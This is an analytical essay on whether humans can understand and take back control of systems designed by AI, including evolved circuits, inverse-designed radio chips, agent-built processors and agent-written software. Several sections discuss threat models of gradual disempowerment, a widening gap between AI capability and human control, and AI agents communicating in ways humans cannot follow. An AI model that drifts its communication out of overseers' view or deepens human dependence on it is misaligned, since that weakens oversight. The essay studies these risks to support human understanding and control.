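# Expertise never held: whether people can understand systems designed by AI

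## The argument and what counts as understanding a system

Machines now design circuits, write programs and prove theorems, and some of what they produce works even though nobody can explain how. Most people lived among devices they could not explain long before AI. With AI, however, society may come to rely on chips, software, infrastructure and scientific results that nobody has ever understood, including their makers. That reliance might be harder to end than ordinary dependence on a machine, because there would be no earlier human knowledge to go back to. Whether it would be depends on whether such systems exist, whether people need to understand a system to take back control of it, and whether they could come to understand it afterwards.

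A pilot who has relied on the autopilot for years may forget how to land by hand. The airline can retrain the pilot, since it has simulators, a manual and instructors who never lost the skill. But a search program can also design a circuit by generating random variants and keeping the ones that perform best. The engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a famous one in the 1990s and was puzzled by how it worked. If such a circuit stops working, its owner has no expert to call, because nobody was ever able to explain it.

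The pilot's problem is *lost expertise*, knowledge that people once had but no longer do. The circuit's owner faces *expertise never held*, knowledge of how a system works that no person has ever had. An *AI-designed system* is a chip, program, network, proof or theory whose form was determined by a machine, which can be anything from a simple search program to a large modern model.

### What recovery can draw on

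People trying to recover a lost skill usually start from records such as manuals, drawings, syllabuses and code comments. Retired experts can add what nobody wrote down. A team that fails to work out how its predecessors did something still knows that people can understand it, because people once did. That gives the team reason to keep looking and its funders reason to keep paying.

When no one has ever held the expertise, there is neither a retired expert nor that guarantee. Automated design can still leave plenty of records: the design file, the goal the program was optimising for, and logs of the candidates it tried and their scores. But these records lack the *design rationale*, the reasons why the design has the form it has and not another. An engineer who makes a bracket thicker can usually name the load that worried them, whereas a search program keeps the thicker bracket because it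 scored higher, and the log shows the score but not the reason for it.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) discussed machines that learned to play checkers and could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. The designer of such a machine knows its learning procedure but not the strategy it develops. Wiener thought that this kind of programming leaves the designer without an effective grasp of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

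A modern language model can write a rationale for its design, which a search program cannot. The rationale helps if it describes the design accurately. People have to check that against the system itself, which is a good part of the work of understanding the system.

However, the system still exists and can be studied. Someone trying to revive a lost craft may have neither a craftsman nor a finished piece, whereas the owner of an unexplained circuit has the working circuit. Engineers can open it, measure it, and remove a component to see what breaks. If the system is software, they can copy it and run a thousand altered versions without touching the original. People have also often acquired expertise that nobody held before them, since most of natural science consists of doing so. No human designed the heart or left notes on it, yet William Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood.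 So the lack of a human predecessor cannot by itself make a system impossible to understand. It does remove the assurance of success and the shortcut of learning from someone who already understands the system. Understanding it may also take a long time, as Harvey did not publish until 1628, although hearts had existed for as long as people had.

A related and better-known worry is that people will lose expertise they once had. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses "enfeeblement", the gradual erosion of human abilities through over-reliance on AI. Weaker skills lead to more reliance, which weakens skills further. The two problems can compound, because a generation that has let its general skill in circuit analysis lapse is poorly placed to study a circuit that nobody has ever explained.

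### What a person who understands a system can do

In this argument, understanding a system means being able to explain how it works, predict what a change to it would do, and repair or rebuild it, all without the AI that designed it. "Comprehension" means the same thing. The definition rests on abilities because others can test them, whereas people often feel they understand something when they don't. Philosophers of science work with similar definitions. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, for instance, use the ability to explain, predict and contest claims. It does not matter how a person acquired the ability. Someone who learned a chip's workings from an AI tutor understands the chip, provided they retain that knowledge without the tutor.

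A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A technician can repair a system by replacing a faulty module without knowing what the module does. A fluent explanation can fit everything a system has done so far and still lead to wrong predictions about what happens if someone changes a part, so prediction is the more demanding test.

Whether a system counts as understood also depends on who is asking and for what purpose. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by the computer scientist and critic Joseph Weizenbaum, Ronni Rosenberg (1980) argued that incomprehensibility depends on the context in which people use a system and the criteria by which they judge it, and is not a property of the system itself. Rosenberg's example is an airline reservation system, which might be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but very hard to understand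 for the analysts who have to modify it. The claim that nobody understands a system is therefore incomplete until someone specifies a purpose. Here the purpose is *taking back control*, which means being able to stop, operate, repair, modify or replace a system without relying on the AI that designed or runs it. The clerks understand the reservation system well enough to operate it, but not to modify it.

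Knowing how to make a thing differs from knowing why it works, and people can have either without the other. Astrophysicists know why stars shine but cannot build one. A factory with the design file for a chip can make copies without knowing why the chip works, and the copies will work as long as conditions stay close to those in which someone tested the original. But if a supplier drops a material, the chip has to run hotter, or somebody finds a security flaw, engineers need to know which features of the design are essential and which are accidents of the search that produced it, and the file does not contain that information. People have run many technologies for decades on know-how alone, so a missing explanation is not automatically an emergency, but it becomes one when the system has to change and people can only copy it.

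People can understand a system collectively even if no one person understands all of it. No single engineer can explain a modern airliner. The person who knows why the turbine blades survive the heat does not know the flight-control software, and neither knows much about fatigue in the wing. But someone at the manufacturer or a supplier understands each of these subjects, and other people specialize in how the parts fit together. Between them they can explain the whole aircraft. This *collective understanding* is the right standard for the argument. One engineer's failure to understand something does not show that a system fails this standard. There must be a part, or an interaction between parts, that nobody in the entire industry can explain.

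Some writers thought such gaps in understanding had already opened before AI played much part. Rosenberg's thesis begins with a 1977 passage in which the political theorist Langdon Winner describes the interconnections of technological society, taken together, as no longer comprehensible to anyone. That may well be true, but it is less worrying than it sounds, because what people have to repair are individual systems, such as pumps and billing systems, and they can generally find someone who understands those. Heidari and Mohseni point out that when earlier tools took over a task, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers, whereas AI can take over a task and leave no one who understands it.

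An AI model can be hard to understand even when what it designs is simple. A large language model has billions of numerical parameters, and researchers can explain only fragments of what they do. Yet if asked for a program that sorts a list, the model may return ten lines that any second-year student can follow. A simple design process can also produce something hard to understand. The evolutionary procedure used to design some circuits (vary, test, keep the best, repeat) takes a minute to explain, but a circuit it produces may take years. Evidence that nobody understands how AI models work internally is therefore not enough to show that nobody can understand what they build. The two questions are the same only when the system being designed is itself an AI model.

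### The argument in three premises

With these terms in place the argument is short.

1. People come to depend on AI-designed systems that nobody understands.
2. Taking back control of those systems requires understanding them.
3. People cannot acquire that understanding afterwards, or cannot acquire it in time.

If all three hold, the dependence could be permanent.

The list does not mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A machine does not have to be cleverer than engineers to produce designs faster than they can study them. Wiener also observed that a machine no more intelligent than people may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that control can become inadequate even if AI does not surpass humans in every cognitive domain, since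 fairly limited systems can cause trouble if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

The argument has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, nobody has learned to understand the systems AI designs, though people could. In the strong form, people could not learn to understand them, or not in the time they would have. If only the weak form holds, premise 3 is false, and the problem resembles deferred maintenance on a very large scale. The dependence might still last indefinitely, because each year putting off the work costs less than doing it. But a government or company could end it by paying for the work, whereas paying would not be enough if the strong form holds.

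Wiener stated the difference in 1960, more carefully than many later writers. He granted that people may be unable to build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand, but he denied that this gives any assurance about when they will understand it. Understanding might not come while the machine was still running, or within "any given number of years or generations". He therefore held the time-limited version of the strong form.

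The time-limited version of the argument establishes permanent dependence only if something keeps forcing people to start studying again. Suppose a hospital network can manage on paper for three days, and its engineers would need three months to understand the AI-designed software that normally runs it. A software failure would cause a crisis, but if the software keeps running, the engineers can study it for three months and end the dependence. They would most likely have to start again because the AI had replaced the design before anyone finished studying it. So how fast people can study systems matters less than how that speed compares with the speed at which the systems change.

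Sienicki and Sienicki have a notation that fits this comparison, although they built it for AI control in general. They write C<sub>AI</sub>(t) for what AI systems can do, at time t, that has serious consequences, and C<sub>control</sub>(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. The gap between them is

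G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t),

and it widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second. They are frank that neither quantity has an agreed measure, which makes this a way of organising questions and not something anyone can compute. They also warn that a widening gap does not show that control has failed, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare. That caution carries over to designs. A growing pile of unexplained systems is compatible with safety if people can do without most of them, or can swap in something simpler.

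They also set a demanding standard for "permanent", counting humanity as permanently disempowered only when it has lost both meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing work over to machines does not establish this, since people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Each step from delegation to permanence needs its own evidence, as does each of the three premises. Examples of unexplained circuits, however many, support only part of premise 1, because they show that such systems exist but not how far anyone depends on them.

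### Who has argued what

Several writers have defended pieces of this argument. None of the works below joins all three premises to the conclusion.

Wiener comes close to premise 3, and he offers an analogy for premise 2. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the brain receives no signal about where the limbs are. Likewise, people with a working off switch can fail to stop a system if they do not know when to press it. The analogy is good, but it supports something weaker than premise 2. In another of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner needed the sales figures, and an account of how the machinery worked would not have helped. Timely information about a system's effects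 may therefore be enough for stopping it, though repairing or modifying it seems to require more.

Rosenberg gives an early version of premises 1 and 2, for software that people wrote. Rosenberg argues that as people depend more on computer systems that nobody understands, they can lose control over the processes that the computers monitor. Users must then either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically. Some systems had grown by gradual additions until nobody could be called their author, which suggests that expertise never held can arise without AI, when enough programmers make enough small changes. But Rosenberg did not hold that the condition was irreversible. The thesis ends with a chapter of remedies, from program verification to better programming practice, though Rosenberg judged that these mostly address the programs and not the larger human arrangements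 around them.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the strongest claim of irreversibility. In its scenario, AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship, and institutions that no longer need human participation gradually stop responding to human interests. Unlike most scenarios of AI catastrophe, this one involves no sudden loss of control, nor any conspiracy among machines. Losses in one domain lead to losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters economic and political behaviour. The result is what the paper calls an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" over the systems that society depends on.

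Kulveit et al.'s account of gradual disempowerment supplies the dependence in premise 1 and a route to permanence that doesn't require a scheming superintelligence. But the mechanism is different, because people lose leverage rather than understanding. Citizens could understand every power station in the country and still have no say, because nobody needs their work any more. They could also keep the authority to have all the stations shut down and rebuilt without understanding how any of them work. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if premises 2 and 3 were both false, so evidence for it is not evidence for those premises.

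Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued in *Science* in June 2026 that the window for understanding AI is narrowing, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*. AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outrun human understanding. The result is "operational opacity", in which people can see the outcomes but the mechanisms behind them get harder to explain. Communication between AI agents may also drift away from human language and patterns of reasoning, which they call "interactional opacity". Meanwhile, the systems build increasingly detailed models of their users, including their fears and social needs, so knowledge accumulates only on the AI side.

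They write mostly about AI models, which includes AI-designed systems where one model designs another. They also stop short of the strong form. The window they describe is narrowing but still open, and they assume this when they propose that systems that contribute to their own development should also produce explanations people can examine, and that researchers should encourage agents to communicate in ways people can follow. They don't ask for complete understanding. They think partial insight can be enough for meaningful oversight, particularly if it exposes a risk before the risk is too deeply embedded to undo. That condition is the closest they come to premise 3, but it concerns how entrenched a system has become, not whether anyone could ever understand it. They also worry that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which belongs to the weak form because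 people who lose interest in a subject could still have learned it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) makes the most direct challenge to this family of arguments. He objects that the scenario in Kulveit et al., and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so their societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies people argue, organise, regulate and sometimes refuse, and Jedlička expects AI to provoke much of this well before the process is complete. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

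The objection has force against premise 1. Dependence isn't inevitable, because people can refuse to rely on systems nobody can explain, or demand an explanation before installing them. The objection is much weaker once people depend on a system and the strong form is true. A parliament could vote to take back control of the electricity grid and find nobody able to run it. Jedlička also lists path dependence and lock-in among his social mechanisms, and these make early choices hard to reverse, so even on his account people would do best to object early.

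## Circuits and chips designed by machine

Premise 1 is that there are AI-designed systems nobody understands, and that people depend on them. Circuits are a good test of both claims because programs have designed them since the 1990s, and a few researchers have later studied why the resulting circuits work.

### A circuit evolved in 1996

The best-known case used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small identical cells. The user loads a string of bits that sets what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) let a program choose the 1,800 bits for a 10-by-10 corner of such a chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided no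 clock and no outside components. Cells that react within a few nanoseconds therefore had to distinguish periods of 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds, which many people thought impossible.

The search ran like this:

1. The program generated fifty random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over each burst.
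3. It scored the circuit by how far its output for one tone differed from its output for the other.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from high-ranking parents, often splicing two strings together and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.
5. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks at five seconds a test.

The score was proportional to

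| k<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>1 kHz</sub> i<sub>t</sub> − k<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>10 kHz</sub> i<sub>t</sub> |,

where i<sub>t</sub> is the summed output voltage during burst t. The constants k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are almost equal. Thompson tuned them so that a circuit which merely copied its input to its output would score zero, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits. An earlier scoring rule, which only checked whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. Nothing in the formula concerns how a circuit should work.

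The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, it gave mostly correct answers, with waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that designers keep either fully on or fully off, and the evolved circuits had started to use the transistors' behavior in between. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared around generation 4,100.

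Thompson then used a second program to find the cells that mattered. It froze cells one after another at a constant 0 or 1 and kept each freeze that did no harm, which left 32 cells unfrozen. Yet a few of these had no connected path by which they could affect the output. Freezing one of them ruined the circuit's performance, even though the result it computed wasn't connected to anything. Two active signals did pass through that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suspected that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

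The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures the laboratory had gone through during the run, but faltered when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb next to the chip or opened all the windows on a cool evening. When he loaded it into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another hundred generations of evolution restored perfect performance, so the search program could repair a circuit that no person could.

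### Explaining it afterwards

In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell published an attempt to explain the circuit. They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contained feedback loops that break the rules of digital design, so it could not fully describe the circuit. But it did show that whenever the input is high, the loops in A and B are cut and their gates settle at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, the loop that holds the output, is also constant during this time.

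Next they fed the circuit single pulses and found that it responds to how long the input stays high, with the correct output appearing within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. This was hard to reconcile with the diagram. A pulse lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz, so the circuit goes quiet almost at once, stays quiet for thousands of times longer than it took to settle, and still produces an output that depends on the pulse's length.

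Thompson and Layzell did not believe it at first and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins one at a time, which sometimes broke the circuit, and saw no activity in any of the loops. They designed a detector on the chip for flickers too brief to see from outside, and it registered none. Neither a software simulation nor a copy built from separate chips ever reproduced the circuit's behaviour.

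In the evolutionary record, the first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had the same logic diagram but always oscillated at the slower rate. The mutation between them must have changed something physical that a logic diagram doesn't show.

They could eventually explain most of the mechanism. The length of the pulse leaves part A in a slightly different starting state, which changes its first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation, and parts B and C turn the difference into a steady output. They successfully simulated that last step. They could also mostly explain the role of the unconnected cells, which all lie on or beside the path of the signals leaving part A, where small changes in delay upset the result. They could not find where the chip stores the length of the pulse. They had ruled out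 circulating signals, self-heating, and gates hovering between 0 and 1, and guessed that it was stored in a stray capacitance that slowly charges or discharges.

The circuit has therefore been explained, with one gap, despite its reputation for being inexplicable. Thompson and Layzell could also reassure a potential user that it is very unlikely to drift into strange behaviour after months of running, because every high half-cycle of the input resets the whole circuit. They still did not understand the circuit in the sense used here, because it did not work when they rebuilt it in other hardware.

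*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes how this line of research stalled and later resumed. The experiments had depended on a chip with an openly documented bit format. The manufacturer discontinued that chip, and the industry moved to encrypted formats. The work resumed only after outsiders had reverse-engineered another company's chip. Whitley and colleagues loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four nominally identical chips of the newer kind and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of almost 6 percent. Circuits that depend on such physical differences do not transfer reliably from one chip to another. No company had built a product around Thompson's circuit, but one that had would have been left with a complete design file and no new chips to load it onto once the supplier stopped making them.

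### Radio chips by inverse design

In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues, at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, published a method for designing parts of wireless chips. This method has a much better chance of being used in products. Wireless chips contain small metal structures, such as antennas, filters and power splitters, whose shape determines how they handle radio waves. An engineer normally picks a known shape, simulates it and adjusts it. *Inverse design* instead starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it.

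*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* summarises the procedure. The researchers divided the area into a grid of pixels, each either metal or empty, and simulated many patterns. They trained a neural network on these examples to predict how a new pattern would radiate and how much of a signal entering at one port would come out at each port. A search program then generated 4,000 random patterns, ran them through the network, kept those closest to the target and altered them to make the next 4,000. Using the network instead of the slow simulation lets the search try far more patterns.

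Each pixel in an n-by-n grid can be on or off, so the grid has 2<sup>n²</sup> possible layouts. The Princeton grids ran from 10 by 10 to 25 by 25. The smallest has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, layouts, and a computer checking a million a second would need some 40 quadrillion years to check them all. A 16-by-16 grid has about 10<sup>77</sup> layouts, and a 17-by-17 grid has more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10<sup>80</sup>. The largest Princeton grid has about 10<sup>188</sup>. A search can check only a tiny fraction of these layouts, so there is no reason to think the good one it finds is the best.

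The team had a handful of the designs fabricated, and they performed much as the network had predicted. A structure 300 micrometres across took about six minutes to design, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, told The Engineer that the AI also produces faulty arrangements and can hallucinate elements that don't work, which human designers then have to correct. *K-TRAIL* (2026), which presents a related generator for such layouts, describes one likely reason. A small change in the geometry of a pixelated structure can greatly change its response, so a layout generated for a target response may miss it. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) describes another problem with random patterns, which tend to contain islands of metal that cannot radiate because they have no electrical path to the feed.

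### Whether people can understand the radio chips

Sengupta said of the structures his group was producing, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." According to The Engineer, he reasoned that a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms, and that no person can understand complexity on that scale.

The size of the search space is a poor reason to think people can't understand a layout, though. There are too many layouts for anyone to examine them all, but understanding one does not require examining the others. A 25-by-25 pattern takes 625 bits to write down, about as many as a sentence of 80 characters. People read sentences of that length without difficulty, even though there are about 10<sup>113</sup> possible strings of 80 letters.

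The physics is also known. Maxwell's equations govern how the metal responds to radio waves, and standard software solves them for any given pattern. An engineer can simulate the effect of removing a pixel without using the network that helped design the chip, and a foundry can manufacture the structure again from the layout file. Engineers can therefore predict and rebuild these chips rather well, and much better than Thompson's circuit, which no simulation could reproduce.

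The engineer lacks the design rationale. The simulator shows how one pattern performs at a time, but not which features generally account for the performance. Because small changes can have large effects, the result for one pattern is a weak guide to the next. An engineer adapting the structure to a new frequency would have little to reason from and would probably run the search again.

Some choices in the design may have no rationale. *K-TRAIL* points out that many different layouts can meet the same target, and that its generator will produce different ones from different random starting points. Whether a particular pixel is metal may therefore have made no difference. Human designs also contain arbitrary choices, but the designer can usually say which they were. With a generated layout, somebody would have to find out by experiment, as Thompson did by freezing cells.

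*Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design* (Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) shows that engineers can recover some of the rest. The group, from Chalmers University of Technology, the University of Surrey and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, used a neural network and an evolutionary search to design a filter on a 13-by-13 grid. The filter passes signals up to 7 GHz with a loss below 0.36 decibels and suppresses those above 9.5 GHz by more than 20 decibels. The group then scanned the electric field above the working filter in half-pixel steps, using a probe with a crystal that changes the polarisation of light as the field changes.

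The scan showed behavior familiar from conventional filters, although the program had been given no information about transmission lines. At frequencies that the filter passes, the field follows a continuous metal path from input to output, much as it would in an ordinary transmission line, though some pixels on the path touch only at their corners. A gap one pixel wide surrounds the path, and the metal beyond the gap probably slows the wave. Near the cut-off frequency, standing waves appear, as they do in a conventional filter made of coupled lines. Above the cut-off, the energy collects near the input and reflects.

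Zhou and colleagues say only that the behaviour "somewhat" corresponds to that of conventional filters. They described the field but did not use their account to predict what moving particular pixels would do and then check, which would have been a stronger test. Still, one team with a good instrument plausibly explained an arbitrary-looking pattern in textbook terms, which counts against reading Sengupta's remark as a permanent limit.

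### Radio chips since 2024

The Princeton group has since widened its aims. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* announces a grant of nearly $10 million for a team led by Sengupta. The partners include the University of Southern California, and the advisers include Qualcomm, Ericsson and Nokia Bell Labs. The 2025 conference paper *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* demonstrates amplifiers operating between 30 and 120 GHz. Sengupta says in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

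Engineers still decide more in some projects than in others. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* describes a system in which engineers define the circuit's architecture and the AI works out the physical layout. In *End to End RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design* (2025), a program trained by trial and error also chooses the components and how they connect. The gap in understanding then extends to the circuit's architecture, because an engineer can no longer count on knowing what each metal structure is for.

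The system that Electronics For You describes also has a setting for how strange its layouts may be. One mode aims for maximum performance, while another produces layouts closer to traditional ones, which engineers can analyse and debug more easily. Customers could therefore avoid at least some of the obscurity by accepting a somewhat worse chip.

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at USC design chips with a program that uses no neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes how the program starts with a shape people can read, such as a spiral. It flips a pixel at random, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change if performance improved. It works across as many as seven stacked layers of metal, and a single component can have 10<sup>324</sup> possible layouts. Chenna estimates that generating enough examples to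 train a network for this would take several decades. Tower Semiconductor has made the chips with its standard process, and one of the amplifiers, smaller than a grain of rice, reaches a power efficiency above 30 percent at the frequencies car radar uses.

Neither of them can say why the designs work. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, told Gruet that he often asks himself whether he can explain why the computer's design is better. His answer is "at this time, no, I can't." Chenna also says there is no explanation "at this point". Both statements are about the present, and they are the clearest evidence in hardware for the weak form of the argument. They offer little support for the strong form, since nobody at USC describes a long attempt at explanation that failed. The method also leaves good material for such an attempt. It starts from a shape that engineers understand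 and makes one change at a time, so if the program logs the changes, engineers could replay them and look for the steps where performance jumped, as Thompson and Layzell did with their circuit's ancestors.

### Processors written by AI agents

AI-designed processors are easier to read than AI-designed radio filters, even though a processor is far more complicated. Thompson gave the reason in 1997, before any of these processors existed. People make circuits manageable by dividing them into parts they can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating this at each higher level. Thompson's search program did not follow these restrictions. Language models write processors in the hardware description languages engineers use, and they have learned from designs that follow the engineers' rules.

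*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes an earlier approach that used less human material, in which a program derived a processor's logic only from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The program took five hours, and the manufactured chip ran Linux about as well as an Intel 80486SX, a processor from the early 1990s. The paper reports that the program had rediscovered the von Neumann architecture, the standard way of organising a computer.

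In March 2026 the company Verkor gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor and received a finished layout file 12 hours later. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reproduces some of the documents the agent wrote along the way, including a stage-by-stage description of the design, which it updated as it made changes, and a bug report that traces a wrong result to instructions the processor should have discarded after a jump. The design is conventional, partly because the original description specified a simple five-stage pipeline. The agent chose other features itself, including a fast multiplier of a well-known type, and the processor's speed is limited by the same circuit path as in the original MIPS processor of the 1980s.

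The agent's written reasoning was sometimes wrong. At one point it reasoned that using fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the chip. That confuses a hardware description, in which the lines all operate at once, with an ordinary program. Timing measurements exposed such errors. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will remain critical for guiding systems like theirs.

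The most thorough analysis so far of an AI-designed processor comes from Berkeley. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to improve BOOM, an open-source processor that university teams had developed for more than a decade. In under a month, the agents made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of benchmark programs, while increasing its chip area by a third. The researchers give short technical descriptions of more than fifty features the agents added, and say all of them draw on earlier work in processor design.

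Cui and colleagues could also explain interactions between the parts, which is where collective understanding is most likely to fail. For a while the agents optimised only the number of instructions completed per clock cycle. The version that did best on this measure had a slowest path 2.5 times as long as the original's, which cancelled the gain. Cui and colleagues traced the problem to a single path from the unit that tracks unfinished instructions, through a cache and the system bus, to the unit that handles memory access. Features from at least four separate rounds of work had combined to create it. The researchers recognised part of it as a classic mistake.

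People also learned about their own design from the agents, which found performance bugs that had been in the human-made processor all along. In one case, the agents noticed that requests to main memory were queueing although the memory had spare capacity. Separate sections of the cache were labelling their requests with the same number, and the memory model handled requests with the same number one at a time. Any computer architect can follow this explanation once an agent has written it down.

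The agents still needed human guidance on a few complex bugs that appeared only in test runs of trillions of instructions. The design was also fitted to the conditions in which the agents had tested it, as Thompson's circuit was, though to a lesser degree. The agents had timing data only for an old, openly documented manufacturing process, and in a modern commercial process the new processor's slowest path is about 14 percent longer than the original's.

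*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. A person set the goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while the agents wrote and tested the design. In each task it handed out, the coordinating agent had to state the hypothesis behind the change and the conditions for accepting it, so the reason for a change was recorded before the change was made.

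All of these processors are legible partly because they resemble earlier ones. Frostbite, a startup's project, may be different. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that the project's agents designed a processor architecture that delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose the 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. On the other fifteen the advantage was 3.83 times, so most of it did not come from tuning to the tests. An engineer studying a truly new architecture has fewer familiar features to recognise. If processors ever embody expertise never held, it is more likely to be in designs of this kind than in improved versions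 of old ones.

A readable design helps only the people who read it. The Berkeley researchers studied one processor closely because it was the subject of their paper. Krishna and colleagues expect that teams of a hundred or more, which now work on one chip at a time, will soon explore many at once and finish the most complex ones in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. The same number of engineers would then have several times as many designs to keep up with and much less time for each.

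As for dependence, the second half of premise 1, AI-designed circuitry has already reached working hardware. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models. The models worked alongside the company's engineers, and people know the chip's purpose and overall structure. The radio structures that nobody can yet explain are mostly research prototypes. If a phone maker adopted one and later regretted it, engineers could go back to a conventional design as long as enough of them still knew how to make one. The conventional design would be somewhat less efficient and take up more chip area.

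## Software and infrastructure written by AI agents

AI agents also write ordinary software, and much more of it than processor designs. A company has to test a chip design thoroughly before it pays a foundry to make it, but it can deploy new code within minutes. It can therefore end up with a program that would be easy to understand but that nobody understands, because nobody has read it.

### Naur's theory of programs

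In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory, and that the program's text is secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it has the form it has. They can also see how best to change the program when people need something new from it. This is close to the definition of understanding used here, including the design rationale.

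One of Naur's two cases concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, a great deal of written discussion of the design, and strong motivation. Yet several of the major extensions it proposed ignored facilities that the documentation covered at length, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

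Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called reviving such a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible".

Naur's discussion supports less than the strong form of the argument, although this claim, taken literally, would make every agent-written program dead from the start and prove something like that form. He says that revival is costly and frustrating and may produce a theory different from the original one. A team that ends up with a different theory has still built a theory, even though it cannot recover the first team's. An agent-written program never had a human team whose theory anyone could recover. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether people can build a new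 theory that is good enough for repairs and changes, as Thompson and Layzell nearly did for their circuit. Naur thought it was usually better to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. His evidence was limited to two cases that he had seen or heard about from people involved.

### Comprehension debt

*The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) lists several names programmers now have for the problem, including "comprehension debt", "cognitive debt" and "epistemic debt", which all appeared within about a year. *Comprehension debt* is the gap between the software a team is responsible for and what its members can explain. The debt metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping immature code to borrowing money. The team saves time now but has more work later, when something breaks or has to change. Some researchers use "cognitive debt" for a different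 problem, the decline of a person's own skills, which is a case of lost expertise.

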